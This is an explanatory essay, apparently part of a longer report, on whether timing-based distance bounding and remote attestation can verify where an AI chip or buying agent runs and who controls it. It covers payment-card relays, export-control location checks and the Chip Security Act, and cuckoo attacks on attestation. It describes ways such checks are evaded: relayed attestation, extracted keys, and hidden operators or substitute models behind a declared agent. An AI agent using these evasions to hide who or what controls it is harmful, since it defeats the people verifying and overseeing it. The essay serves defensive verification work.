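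Their remedy is to put a Trusted Platform Module, a tamper-resistant chip, in the terminal. The chip signs the time when the terminal sends its number and again when the card's number comes back. In one version the bank compares the difference with the card's limit, and in another the card does so before it authorises the payment. Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues, in *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, built both Mastercard's check and the version in which the bank compares the times. Both were practical against relays of the size people had demonstrated on payment cards.

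A wholesaler who times an agent personally has the right incentives, because the wholesaler bears the loss if the agent isn't what it seems. If the orders instead come through an online marketplace that runs the check for its sellers and takes a commission on every sale, the marketplace is in the terminal's position. A wholesaler who receives only a "passed" result knows as little as the bank did, and would need times signed by hardware that the marketplace can't alter.

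Few of these ideas are used in shops. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on contactless cards, Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025) found no effective protection against relays in EMV, a standard with 12.8 billion cards in use. They knew of no card or terminal that offered any of the proposed checks. Most of the attacks they describe involve relaying, which can be done with two Android phones. Wrongly rejected payments also drive customers away and can cost more than fraud, according to the survey, so commercial pressure doesn't favour strict checks.

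The checks also have weaknesses. Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV Relay Protection*, got past Visa's proposed check with modified phones. They found that Mastercard's time limits would be more reliable one layer down, in the radio standard that governs how a card and a reader exchange data, and designed a replacement that does the timing there. Their web page, *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, reports that Mastercard and the standard's owner, EMVCo, have accepted the design and that it is being integrated into the radio standard. Hofmeier and colleagues cite the 2022 work as showing that the proposed checks are ineffective, which seems right for Visa's check but too strong for Mastercard's, given the experiments with it.

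Radu and colleagues also showed that an attacker could use a relay to take a payment of any amount from a locked iPhone if its owner had set up a Visa card for public transport. Either Apple or Visa could have fixed the flaw alone, but neither had done so by 2024, according to *Apple Pay in Transit Mode*. In *More is Less*, Pavlides, Clee and colleagues (2025) trace failures in contactless payments to extra features like this transit setting, which phone makers, card networks and terminal companies add independently.

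Ultra-wideband radio looks more promising because it uses the very short pulses that a good distance-bounding channel needs. The Swiss company 3DB Access, founded in 2013, built an ultra-wideband chip for car keys that measures distance to within about 10 centimetres. The chip is designed to counter relays to an honest key, but not the other frauds. Researchers have since published attacks that shorten the distance measured by the kind of ultra-wideband ranging found in modern phones.

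Newer versions of Wi-Fi can also measure distance securely by using a signal that an attacker can't predict, but their weak point is configuration. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) finds that reused counters, known keys or a disabled security option can make the signal predictable, which makes it much more practical to fake a shorter distance. Such attacks should leave traces of interference, but few practical methods can detect them reliably.

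### The operator as accomplice

The diner, the shopper and the car owner in the relays so far were all victims. They would have stopped the fraud if they had known about it, and their devices followed the rules throughout. The attacker could not remove the delay added by the relay, which is what the verifier measures.

In distance bounding, an operator who conceals a person or a remote model is a complicit prover. Suppose the catering firm in Leeds, whose buying agent runs on a computer in Frankfurt, has told the wholesaler that a model makes the purchases, but an employee in Lisbon chooses the goods. The firm arranged this, benefits from it and controls both ends of the connection. The relevant cases are therefore terrorist fraud and rental fraud, not mafia fraud, in which the prover is a victim and which distance bounding handles best.

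The arrangement is terrorist fraud if the key is in Lisbon and the employee helps the Frankfurt computer answer challenges. It is closer to rental fraud if the key is in Frankfurt and the firm lets somebody else act through the agent that holds it. An agent's key would normally be on the computer that runs the agent, so the second arrangement is more likely. It is also harder to detect, because the measured distance is correct.

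Cremers and colleagues call a distance bound correct if the prover "or his identifying key" is within it. The Frankfurt key is within the bound, so by that definition no attack has occurred. Their formal model is even more permissive. It accepts a result about a dishonest prover if any dishonest partner is within the bound, because the partners could have shared their keys. A security proof in that model therefore doesn't rule out a hidden controller.

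The comparison with the two frauds is also imperfect, because a hidden controller has an easier task than either of the fraudsters that cryptographers had in mind. An accomplice at a border has to answer the officer's challenges, but the employee in Lisbon only has to choose the olive oil, because the chip in Frankfurt answers the challenges. A person who rents a passport has to carry it, while the employee can stay in Lisbon.

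A pass over 32 rounds of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol has a likelihood ratio of 10,000 against a relay to an honest prover but only 1 against hidden control, because the Frankfurt chip passes equally often whether a model or the employee chooses the goods. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons had made the underlying point about identity cards. Bengio and colleagues quote him as saying that a system that doesn't check the person's body "is identifying the key rather than the individual".

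### Making help cost the key

Cryptographers have tried to deter provers from helping accomplices. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) describes a protocol designed so that a prover can't give an accomplice enough help to pass the distance check without also giving away its long-term key.

The prover encrypts its long-term key with a fresh one-time key, then commits to two strings of bits, the one-time key and the encrypted long-term key. In each timed round, the verifier's challenge selects one string, and the prover sends the next bit from it. The verifier sees only about half of each string, which isn't enough to work out the long-term key. An accomplice near the verifier doesn't know which string each challenge will select, so it needs both, and anybody with both can decrypt the long-term key. At the end, the prover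 shows that the two strings come from the key registered in its name.

A lighter version for small devices uses XOR as the encryption. Suppose the long-term key is 1011 and the one-time key is 0110. The first string is the one-time key, and the second is the XOR of the two keys, which has a 1 wherever they differ, giving 1101. If the challenges select the first, second, second and first strings in turn, the correct replies are 0, 1, 0, 0. An accomplice who holds both strings can answer any challenge, but can also XOR them to recover the long-term key. An accomplice with only one string has a three-in-four chance of replying correctly in each round, the same as a relay attacker against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol.

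The idea has proved difficult to implement. According to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), Avoine, Lauradoux and Martin found that a split into two parts was not enough to stop terrorist fraud and recommended three. In 2008 Kim and colleagues published a protocol nicknamed the Swiss-knife because it was meant to resist distance, mafia and terrorist fraud at once. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Peris-Lopez, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2009) showed that on cheap tags with short random numbers, the measure meant to deter dishonest owners could reveal an honest owner's long-term key to someone who only listened to enough sessions. SKI, a family of protocols from 2013, came with security proofs.

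Even a perfect version assumes that the owner cares about keeping the key. Bussard and Bagga describe it as so valuable that the prover shouldn't reveal it to anybody. An owner conspiring with another person has good reasons to keep it secret, since the accomplice could later impersonate the owner, or the key could become evidence against them. Those reasons disappear if the key is stolen, as Cremers and colleagues note. They are also weak when the "accomplice" is the catering firm's own employee or its second server, because a firm that trusts both ends can put its key on both.

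But suppose the firm would never copy its key. At ten o'clock the employee in Lisbon tells the agent to take the cheaper olive oil, and at five past ten the Frankfurt chip answers 32 challenges correctly and on time. The employee's message contained no bits from either string, so nobody has revealed any part of the key. Bussard and Bagga's protocol deters people from helping somebody else answer challenges, but a willing key holder can take advice and still answer the challenges itself. The same is true if the advice arrives during the session, between timed exchanges.

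### Locking the key away from its owner

Beth and Desmedt proposed a tamper-resistant device as a defense against a willing accomplice. Their theorem about the grandmasters requires both players to take exactly the agreed time, and a player who is in on the fraud won't. A sealed device can hold the key and enforce the timing even against its owner's wishes, so the owner can't give the key away or answer early to make up for a relay's delay.

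This defence works only if the owner can't open the device, copy the key or speed up the clock. It also needs somebody to install the key. Bengio and colleagues suggest a central authority that creates the keys, issues the devices and erases its own copies, but they also ask whether that authority is trustworthy. If all these conditions hold, the device is a good defence against terrorist fraud, but it doesn't prevent rental, because the owner can still lend it to somebody.

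It also does not cover advice. Anna, one of the grandmasters, might enter her moves into such a device, which releases each one after exactly 60 seconds. The fixed interval lets Boris be confident that a move came from Anna's device without a relay. But if a friend beside Anna suggests the move after 20 seconds, the device still releases it at 60. The friend could also have prepared her opening the night before.

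Putting the whole agent inside the sealed device, including the model, would make secret consultation harder, but the agent would still need instructions from its operator. An instruction to avoid one supplier might be an ordinary preference or an order from a hidden controller, and a distance check can't show which it is.

Bengio and colleagues proposed the more drastic measure of cutting off communication during the check. The owner hands over the card, and the verifier shuts it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. According to Bussard and Bagga, isolation stops distance, mafia and terrorist fraud, but it is awkward to use and hard to deploy. It would be harder still with an agent that negotiates over the internet and consults a model on another continent. Even if the wholesaler managed to isolate it, the agent would still have every instruction it had received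 beforehand.

The only practical remedy for rental that Desmedt and colleagues could see was to make people show their passports constantly, perhaps every day at every street corner, as in a police state. Frequent checks work on people because Alice can't use her passport at home while Brigitte has it abroad, but the Frankfurt chip can serve the employee in Lisbon without leaving its rack. Constant checks are less of a burden on software than on people, and the wholesaler could easily challenge the chip every second, but this would only confirm that the chip is in Frankfurt.

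If the wholesaler asks a question and the agent then waits for the employee to decide, the consultation delays the agent's answer but not the chip's.

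## How much precision survives on real networks and with real models?

Whether the wholesaler could notice that delay depends on how much the agent's reply times already vary. Both the network and the model add variation, and the model usually adds far more. The most useful evidence about networks comes from people who want to enforce US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips. They have been working out how closely a timed reply over the internet can locate a chip.

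### From milliseconds to kilometres

At the speed of light in a vacuum, a responder can be up to 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Most internet traffic travels through optical fibre, which slows light to about two thirds of that speed and reduces the distance to about 100 kilometres.

| Round-trip time | Greatest possible distance, at the speed of light | Reach of a straight optical fibre |
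|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1.5 km | 1 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 12 milliseconds | 1,800 km | 1,200 km |
| 200 milliseconds | 30,000 km | 20,000 km |
| 7.1 seconds | 1.07 million km | 710,000 km |

Only the middle column gives a guarantee. A microwave link can carry a signal faster than fibre, which is why share traders have paid for chains of microwave towers between Chicago and New Jersey. A verifier that assumed fibre speeds could therefore place a prover using such a link closer than it really is. Most honest replies make the prover seem farther away than it is, because cables rarely run straight.

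Light could travel to the far side of the Earth and back in about 133 milliseconds, so any reply slower than that could have come from anywhere on the planet.

### Where the extra time comes from

Network companies choose routes by price and contract as well as by distance, so a message between two neighbouring cities may pass through a third, and the route can change from one minute to the next. Each router also sends packets out one at a time. A full-sized packet of 1,500 bytes takes 12 microseconds to send over a gigabit-per-second link, so a queue of 100 of them delays the next packet by 1.2 milliseconds. The verifier measures only the total time, so it can't tell this delay from travel time and has to allow for another 180 kilometres.

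Wireless links add more delay. A Wi-Fi device waits for the channel to be free and resends any data that interference garbles. Satellites in geostationary orbit are almost 36,000 kilometres up. A challenge and its reply make four trips between the ground and the satellite, which takes nearly half a second even if the two parties are on the same street.

Response time also depends on the computer at the other end, which may be busy with other work, and on the model. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a piece of text about the length of a short word. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 300 tokens takes 6 seconds and one of 320 takes 6.4. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can easily produce answers that differ by that much.

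The company that runs the model also groups many customers' requests into batches to make better use of its chips. A request may wait for a place in a batch, and may run more slowly when the batch is full. An agent often makes several requests before it replies, and may search the web or run a program in between.

### Keeping the quickest reply

These causes can only add time to the round trip, so the verifier can remove much of the jitter by repeating the exchange and keeping only the quickest reply.

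The wholesaler's four timings of the buying agent were 240, 252, 238 and 410 milliseconds. The average is 285, but it includes whatever delayed the fourth reply. Each timing sets a valid upper limit on the agent's distance, and the shortest sets the tightest limit. That limit is 35,700 kilometres, which is still useless because the agent spent most of the 238 milliseconds working. The method works much better with a device that answers almost instantly. In a few hundred attempts, at least one exchange will probably encounter nearly empty queues and take close to the minimum time that the cables and the device allow.

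The verifier needs a fresh, long random number for every attempt. With one-bit challenges, a distant prover could reply early by guessing, and over hundreds of attempts some of the guesses would be right. The result applies only to the moment of the quickest exchange, since somebody could move the device afterwards.

However many times the verifier tries, only a quick reply proves anything about distance, because a prover can add delay but can't beat light.

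### Finding a smuggled chip

GPUs are the processors that train and run AI models. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives a central estimate of 100,000 restricted GPUs smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. In a typical case, a shell company in a third country buys the chips legally and then disappears.

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track AI chips because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, compared the alternatives in *Location Verification for AI Chips* and concluded that delay-based methods look the most promising.

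Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the institute, explains the procedure in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends a signal to a chip that is supposed to be in, for example, Malaysia. The chip replies with proof of its identity, made with a secret key. The landmark uses the delay to calculate the chip's maximum distance, which defines a circle around the landmark. With several landmarks, the area where the circles overlap gives the chip's rough position.

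A landmark in Kuala Lumpur would be about 1,900 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. If the chip answered within 12 milliseconds, it could not be on Hainan or in mainland China. A data centre elsewhere on the Malay Peninsula should answer in time, even with indirect cable routes and some queueing delay. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru would be hard to distinguish from the same landmark, because only a narrow strait separates them.

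Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, a chip that the United States restricts. They used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as landmarks, so regulators might not need to build their own network. If they did, IAPS estimates that 100 to 500 new servers would be enough, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The institute also suggests that changing the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million.

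### Ten microseconds and a mile

A landmark inside the data centre could locate a chip much more precisely. Bill Foster, a physicist who represents Illinois in Congress, describes a version of this in his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted device at a known position sends a cryptographic challenge to each GPU, which signs it and sends it back. Foster says that if the exchange takes under 10 microseconds, the GPU is no more than a mile away. Light travels 3 kilometres in that time, or 1.5 kilometres each way, which is slightly less than a mile.

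The trusted device could be as simple as a tamper-proof iPhone, connected by fibre to the data centre's internal network. Satellites would establish the phone's location, and the phone would then contact each GPU in turn to confirm it was there. At 10 microseconds per GPU, checking a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would take one second.

The 10 microseconds have to cover the signing as well as the travel. If a chip needed a millisecond to sign, the same check would show only that it was within about 150 kilometres. Hancke and Kuhn solved this problem for contactless cards by doing the slow cryptography before the timed exchange, and chip designers could do the same. Most of the improvement over an internet landmark comes from the short, fast network inside the building, which has no distant routers to add delay.

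Frequent checks matter because chips can move. Foster describes a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and found in order, but that was empty when the inspectors returned within a couple of weeks. A device that checked every hour whether the chips were present would have detected their removal the same day, though not where they had gone.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

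Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already lets customers monitor their GPUs and check each one's location and identity. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs over the internet) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

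Accounts differ on how much Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence depends on timing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions both reports from the servers and communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) emphasises signed self-reports from the hardware, which Nvidia supports only on its two newest families of chips. The difference matters because a signature shows which chip sent a report, but a location in that report is only as reliable as the source the chip got it from. Desmedt's early suggestion that provers sign their own satellite coordinates had the same weakness. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

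Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and Foster co-sponsored in the House, would require location checks for advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, the Act was not yet law and the final text of the package had not appeared.

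The Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily lead to the use of timing measurements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic visits to the buyer's site, and gives the department a year to impose one, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" visits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

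The March version would also make the Commerce Department write a rule requiring a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is outside forbidden countries. A slow reply still wouldn't prove that the chip had moved, but somebody would have to explain it, so the chip's owner would have a reason to make sure it replied quickly.

### The dispute over the Act

Supporters say the method is cheap, uses keys already in the chips, and reveals nothing about a customer's data. They see it as a source of leads for an agency with too few inspectors. Some critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for a compulsory back door into encrypted communications. In reply, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside permitted areas.

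The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's own representatives said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software make it hard to believe that the basic technique is infeasible.

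The industry's commercial objections are stronger. Foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports its location to an American authority, and some might turn to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Honest buyers also face more paperwork. A sales executive at an Nvidia reseller with customers in Malaysia called the new requirements "another hurdle", but told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped get orders approved. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

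*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, concludes that a central system of timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible option. It would help enforcement and make smuggling more expensive, at an affordable but not trivial cost. But the methods also have "significant shortcomings", which CSET thinks have received too little attention.

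CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company that ran them would be checking its own customers. The same issue arose with payment terminals, because a shop that earns money from every sale has little reason to enforce a time limit.

### How accurate, and how easy to fool?

Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy of timed checks over the internet at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, so these checks can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. The queue of 100 packets described earlier would cause a larger error than that.

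Twenty miles is the best case, and typical results are worse. In 2022 Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz published a system in which computers on the internet check one another's claimed locations by timing messages, with a median error of under 100 kilometres. That is accurate enough to place a chip in Malaysia rather than China, but it would not be enough near many borders. Half of the errors were also larger than the median.

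Those figures describe computers that weren't trying to deceive anyone, but a smuggler would be. In 2010, Phillipa Gill and colleagues found that a dishonest computer could mislead delay-based location methods, but that the more precisely it tried to fake a position, the easier the attempt was to detect. In 2017, AbdelRahman Abdou, Ashraf Matrawy and Paul van Oorschot reported a more worrying result, in which dishonest computers misrepresented their position by more than 15,000 kilometres and in some cases appeared within 100 kilometres of a place they had chosen.

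These results are less damaging to chip checks than to ordinary internet geolocation, which converts each delay into a probable distance and then picks the place that fits best. Extra delay looks like extra distance, so it can shift the answer. A check that relies only on the speed of light just rules places out, and extra delay means that it rules out fewer. AI Frontiers points out that a chip whose replies are too slow could appear to be almost anywhere on Earth, which would itself look suspicious. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, makes the same argument in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

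That argument works only if chips that haven't been smuggled nearly always reply quickly. If one legitimate data centre in five had a congested connection, a slow reply would be weak evidence of smuggling, and inspectors would waste many visits. Congestion usually passes, so the verifier can try again at night and keep the quickest reply. If a chip's replies stay slow for a month, congestion is unlikely to be the cause.

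A chip in a forbidden country could pass a well-designed light-speed check only if somebody extracted its key or interfered with a landmark. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very hard to extract. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, though a determined smuggler might obtain them. Voltgrid News reports a warning that attackers with enough money and skill could fake a chip's presence in an approved location. So the check's security, like that of the sealed devices Beth and Desmedt proposed, depends on the owner being unable to extract the key.

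### When the model is slower than the network

The chip checks work because signing a number takes little time, but an agent's decision takes much longer. Suppose the buying agent needs 7.1 seconds to answer the wholesaler's question, as one AI agent did in a timed test. At the speed of light, that limits the distance to 1.07 million kilometres, nearly three times as far as the Moon.

Subtracting an estimate of the time the agent spent deciding wouldn't help much, because an error of a tenth of a second in the estimate shifts the distance limit by 15,000 kilometres.

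Even without estimating distance, the extra delay from a secret consultation would also be hard to detect, because signals take so little time to travel within the Earth. A fibre round trip to the far side of the planet takes about 0.2 seconds, less than 3% of the agent's 7.1 seconds. Lisbon is only about 1,900 kilometres from Frankfurt, so a question could get there and back in 19 milliseconds, and one extra word in the agent's answer could take longer than that.

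Some invented figures show how weak the evidence would be. Suppose an honest agent's replies take 7.1 seconds on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. A dishonest agent's replies have the same spread but take 0.2 seconds longer on average because of a detour to the far side of the Earth. The wholesaler receives a reply after 10.1 seconds, which is slower than about 98% of honest ones. Yet a reply that slow is only 1.3 times as probable with the detour as without it. If the wholesaler thought there was a 10% chance of a detour before the reply, that chance rises to about 13%.

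Averaging many replies would help if everything else stayed the same. With 900 replies, the uncertainty in the average falls to 0.05 seconds, and a shift of 0.2 seconds would be clear. To detect the 19 milliseconds to Lisbon as clearly, the wholesaler would need about 100,000 replies. It would also need to know the average without the detour to within a few milliseconds, and the only agent it can measure is the one it suspects. An update to the model, a longer price list or a busy week at the AI company could easily change the average by more than the detour would.

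Keeping the smallest of many timings doesn't solve this problem either. In a network, physics sets the minimum time for a given distance, but a model's minimum time depends on its size, the chips it runs on and the length of its answer, none of which the wholesaler can observe. A hidden model may also do the work instead of the declared one. If the Frankfurt computer secretly forwards the question to a faster model that needs only 5 seconds, the reply arrives sooner.

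The employee in Lisbon would add more than 19 milliseconds because people need time to read and decide. The time spent reading and deciding would be the same if the employee were sitting beside the computer in Frankfurt, so any evidence it provides is about the limits of human speed rather than distance.

The wholesaler can avoid the model's variability by timing a quick signature instead of a decision. A device in the Frankfurt data centre, like the one Foster proposes, could show that the agent's signing key was within a mile. But the chip signs quickly only because it makes no decision, so the measurement locates the key and not whoever chose the olive oil. Connecting the key to a particular model requires remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware about the software it is running.

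Chip regulators face the same gap. According to Voltgrid News, timed checks can't show who is using a chip, which matters when companies rent chips out over the internet. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Malaysia, and every one would pass its location check because none had moved. The US government has responded with separate measures. The Commerce Department issued rules on remote access in November 2026, and the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached alongside the Chip Security Act, also covers the remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

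## Can timing show which machine or model produced an answer?

Suppose timing has satisfied the wholesaler that the signing chip is in Frankfurt. The catering firm also says that a particular model, running on the same computer, chooses the goods. To believe this, the wholesaler needs evidence for three claims: that this chip answered, that this model ran on it, and that nothing else shaped the model's input. A distance check supports only the claim about the chip. For the claim about the model, the wholesaler can get a signed statement from the hardware about its software, time the computer while it works, or study the model's answers.

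### Remote attestation

*An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) defines attestation as an operation by which software proves that a specific program is running in specific hardware. In remote attestation, the party that wants the proof is on another machine. Many PCs can provide it with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the kind of chip that Chothia and colleagues wanted to put in payment terminals. It works like this:

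1. As the computer loads software, it records a hash of each program in the TPM. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, so that the computer can't reuse an old statement.
3. The TPM signs the nonce and the recorded hashes with a private key that software can't read.
4. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. It then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.

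For an AI model, the hashes would have to cover both the program that loads the model and the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Large models usually run on GPUs, so the statement would have to cover those too. Intel, AMD and Nvidia now sell processors with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine's software isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Intel calls each of these areas an enclave in its SGX technology.

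### The cuckoo attack

The certificate shows that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in. Bryan Parno pointed out in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008) that this allows what he called a cuckoo attack. Suppose Alice wants to know whether her PC is safe to use, but malware on it forwards her challenge to a computer that the attacker owns and that runs exactly the software she hopes to find. The TPM in the attacker's computer signs a true statement about that computer's software, the malware passes the statement back, and Alice types her secrets into the infected PC.

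The Frankfurt computer could likewise pass on a genuine statement from a machine that runs the declared model, even though a different model on another machine chose the olive oil.

Checking distance by measuring the delay a relay adds wouldn't be enough to expose this one, because the TPMs of 2008 took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied between brands and from one signature to the next. Parno calculates that light could circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM produced one signature. Disconnecting the PC from the network wouldn't be enough either, because an attacker who owns a TPM can extract its key and give it to the malware in advance.

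Parno also suggests a barcode on the computer's case that encodes the identity of its TPM, and a special port that connects directly to the chip. Both would help someone standing in front of the machine, but not a wholesaler in another country.

Hardware has become faster since then, but *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) finds that signing times still vary far too much for distance bounding. It also points out that proximity identifies a device only if no other device is in range, which is rarely true in a data centre.

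### Adding a distance check to attestation

Dhar, Puddu and colleagues (2020), in *ProximiTEE*, kept the slow signature out of the timed part, much as Brands and Chaum had. They built ProximiKey, a small trusted device that plugs into a computer's USB port. It first carries out an ordinary attestation of the enclave, learns the enclave's public key in the process, and uses that key to set up an encrypted channel. It then times 50 exchanges, in each of which it sends a random number and the enclave adds one and sends back the result. Only the enclave that passed the attestation can decrypt the number, so the measured delay is that of the software the signature describes.

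Puddu's doctoral thesis reports that replies from an enclave on the same computer took 185 microseconds on average, while relayed replies took 264. The test conditions favoured the relay. The researchers connected its two computers with a one-metre cable, assumed that the attacker could compute every answer instantly, and halved the measured network delay to represent faster equipment.

The device accepts the enclave if at least 30% of the replies, or 15 out of 50, arrive within 186 microseconds. By the thesis's calculation, an honest enclave fails this test about once in 43 million attempts, and a relay passes with a probability of 3.55 × 10^−34. The relay figure is an extrapolation from single rounds, because an event that rare could not have been observed in the 20 million rounds the researchers ran. It holds only if the delay in one round is independent of the delay in the next. On a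 real network, quick replies tend to come in runs, so the true probability could be much higher, though it might still be negligible.

ProximiTEE detects a relay over one metre of cable because ordinary network equipment is slow. The speed of light has almost no effect on this result, since light could travel 28 kilometres and back in 186 microseconds. Some data centres use faster connections, such as InfiniBand, with delays as low as 7 microseconds. The prototype's own timings vary by 10 to 20 microseconds, so it can't reliably rule out a relay over such a connection to another server in the same rack. Puddu considers this relay less dangerous, because the attacker usually has no more power over the second server than over the first. It would matter more to the wholesaler, since the catering firm could rent two neighbouring servers and run a different model on each.

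After the first test, ProximiKey keeps checking, at 83 rounds a second in the example given. If two replies within a short window each take 205 microseconds or more, it ends the connection and revokes the computer's approval. Puddu estimates a 0.016% chance of this happening to a legitimate computer in ten years.

The design assumes that malware may control the computer's operating system but that the attacker can't physically reach the machine. This assumption would suit the wholesaler if independent data centre staff attached the device and looked after the server. If the catering firm kept the server in its own office, it would have physical access, which would make it more like the willing accomplice in terrorist fraud than a victim of malware.

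*PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relayed attestation without a clock. Two protected programs on the same processor can each derive a secret key that no other processor can. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce, and the other has to decrypt it. If the request has gone to a different machine, the keys don't match and decryption fails. This removes the need to choose a time limit, but it shows only that the two programs share a machine, not where that machine is.

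### When someone can reach the hardware

All these methods rely on the attestation key staying secret. In 2025 researchers announced several physical attacks on trusted execution environments. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that one of them, TEE.fail, works against the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. It can extract the attestation key from Intel processors. Whoever holds that key can read or alter what runs in the enclave while assuring the verifier that the machine is secure.

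Manufacturers and their customers had sometimes promised more than this. The same article quotes Nvidia as saying that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Intel, by contrast, said that WireTap, another of the 2025 attacks, was outside its products' threat model because the attack required physical access to the hardware, according to SecurityWeek.

That reply is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts, but it doesn't help the wholesaler, who is worried about the person in charge of the machine. The value of a signed statement now depends on who can open the server's case, and therefore on where the server is. The timed location checks proposed for exported AI chips could help establish that location, but they too depend on the chip's key staying secret.

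ProximiTEE has the same weakness. With a stolen key, software on the target computer could imitate an enclave and pass every timing test, because it really would be nearby. Dhar and colleagues propose starting the computer once from ProximiKey, which stores a new secret in the real enclave before anything else can run. After that, a key stolen from another processor is useless. This defence requires that the computer's built-in startup software is trustworthy and that the person who performs this startup is honest.

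### Timed software attestation

Some researchers have tried to avoid special hardware by relying on timing instead of a protected key. Arvind Seshadri and colleagues built two such systems, SWATT for small embedded devices in 2004 and Pioneer for PCs in 2005.

In SWATT, the verifier sends a random number that determines the order in which the device reads its own memory. The device combines everything it reads into a checksum. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it can compute the correct checksum, and it knows how long an unmodified device takes. Malicious code that has changed the memory has to keep each changed value from changing the checksum, which adds a little work to every read.

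Repeating the reads makes the difference large enough to measure. If an honest device needs 10 nanoseconds per read and a tampered one needs 11, 100 million reads take the honest device 1 second and the tampered one 1.1 seconds. A verifier could detect that extra tenth of a second despite a few milliseconds of jitter.

Timing a checksum can show which device computed it only if the verifier knows exactly how fast the device's processor is, nobody can write a faster version of the checksum program, and the device gets no outside help. If the checksum takes the device one second, a helper twice as fast would finish in half a second, leaving enough time for a fibre round trip to anywhere on Earth. A longer checksum would increase the helper's lead.

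Parno objects that Pioneer requires the user to cut off the PC's network access, which is hard to do reliably. The user would also need detailed knowledge of the hardware, which few people have. Pioneer suits an AI agent even less, because the agent needs the network to do its job and may run on rented machines whose exact speed the wholesaler doesn't know.

### The rhythm of a model's answer

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model has produced it. A client can therefore measure the time to first token, which includes waiting in a queue and processing the prompt, and the gaps between later tokens. *Mirage* (2026) writes the total time for an answer of N tokens as

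total = TTFT + ITL_2 + ITL_3 + … + ITL_N,

where TTFT is the time to first token and ITL_i is the gap before token i. If the first token takes half a second and the other 299 follow at intervals of 20 milliseconds, the answer takes 6.48 seconds.

Distance adds the same delay to every token, so it doesn't change the gaps between them. If a model sends tokens 20 milliseconds apart and a detour delays each one by 19 milliseconds, they still arrive 20 milliseconds apart. Only changes in the delay affect the gaps. A client could therefore use the gaps to recognise a model without knowing how far away it is, but the gaps can't show where the model is.

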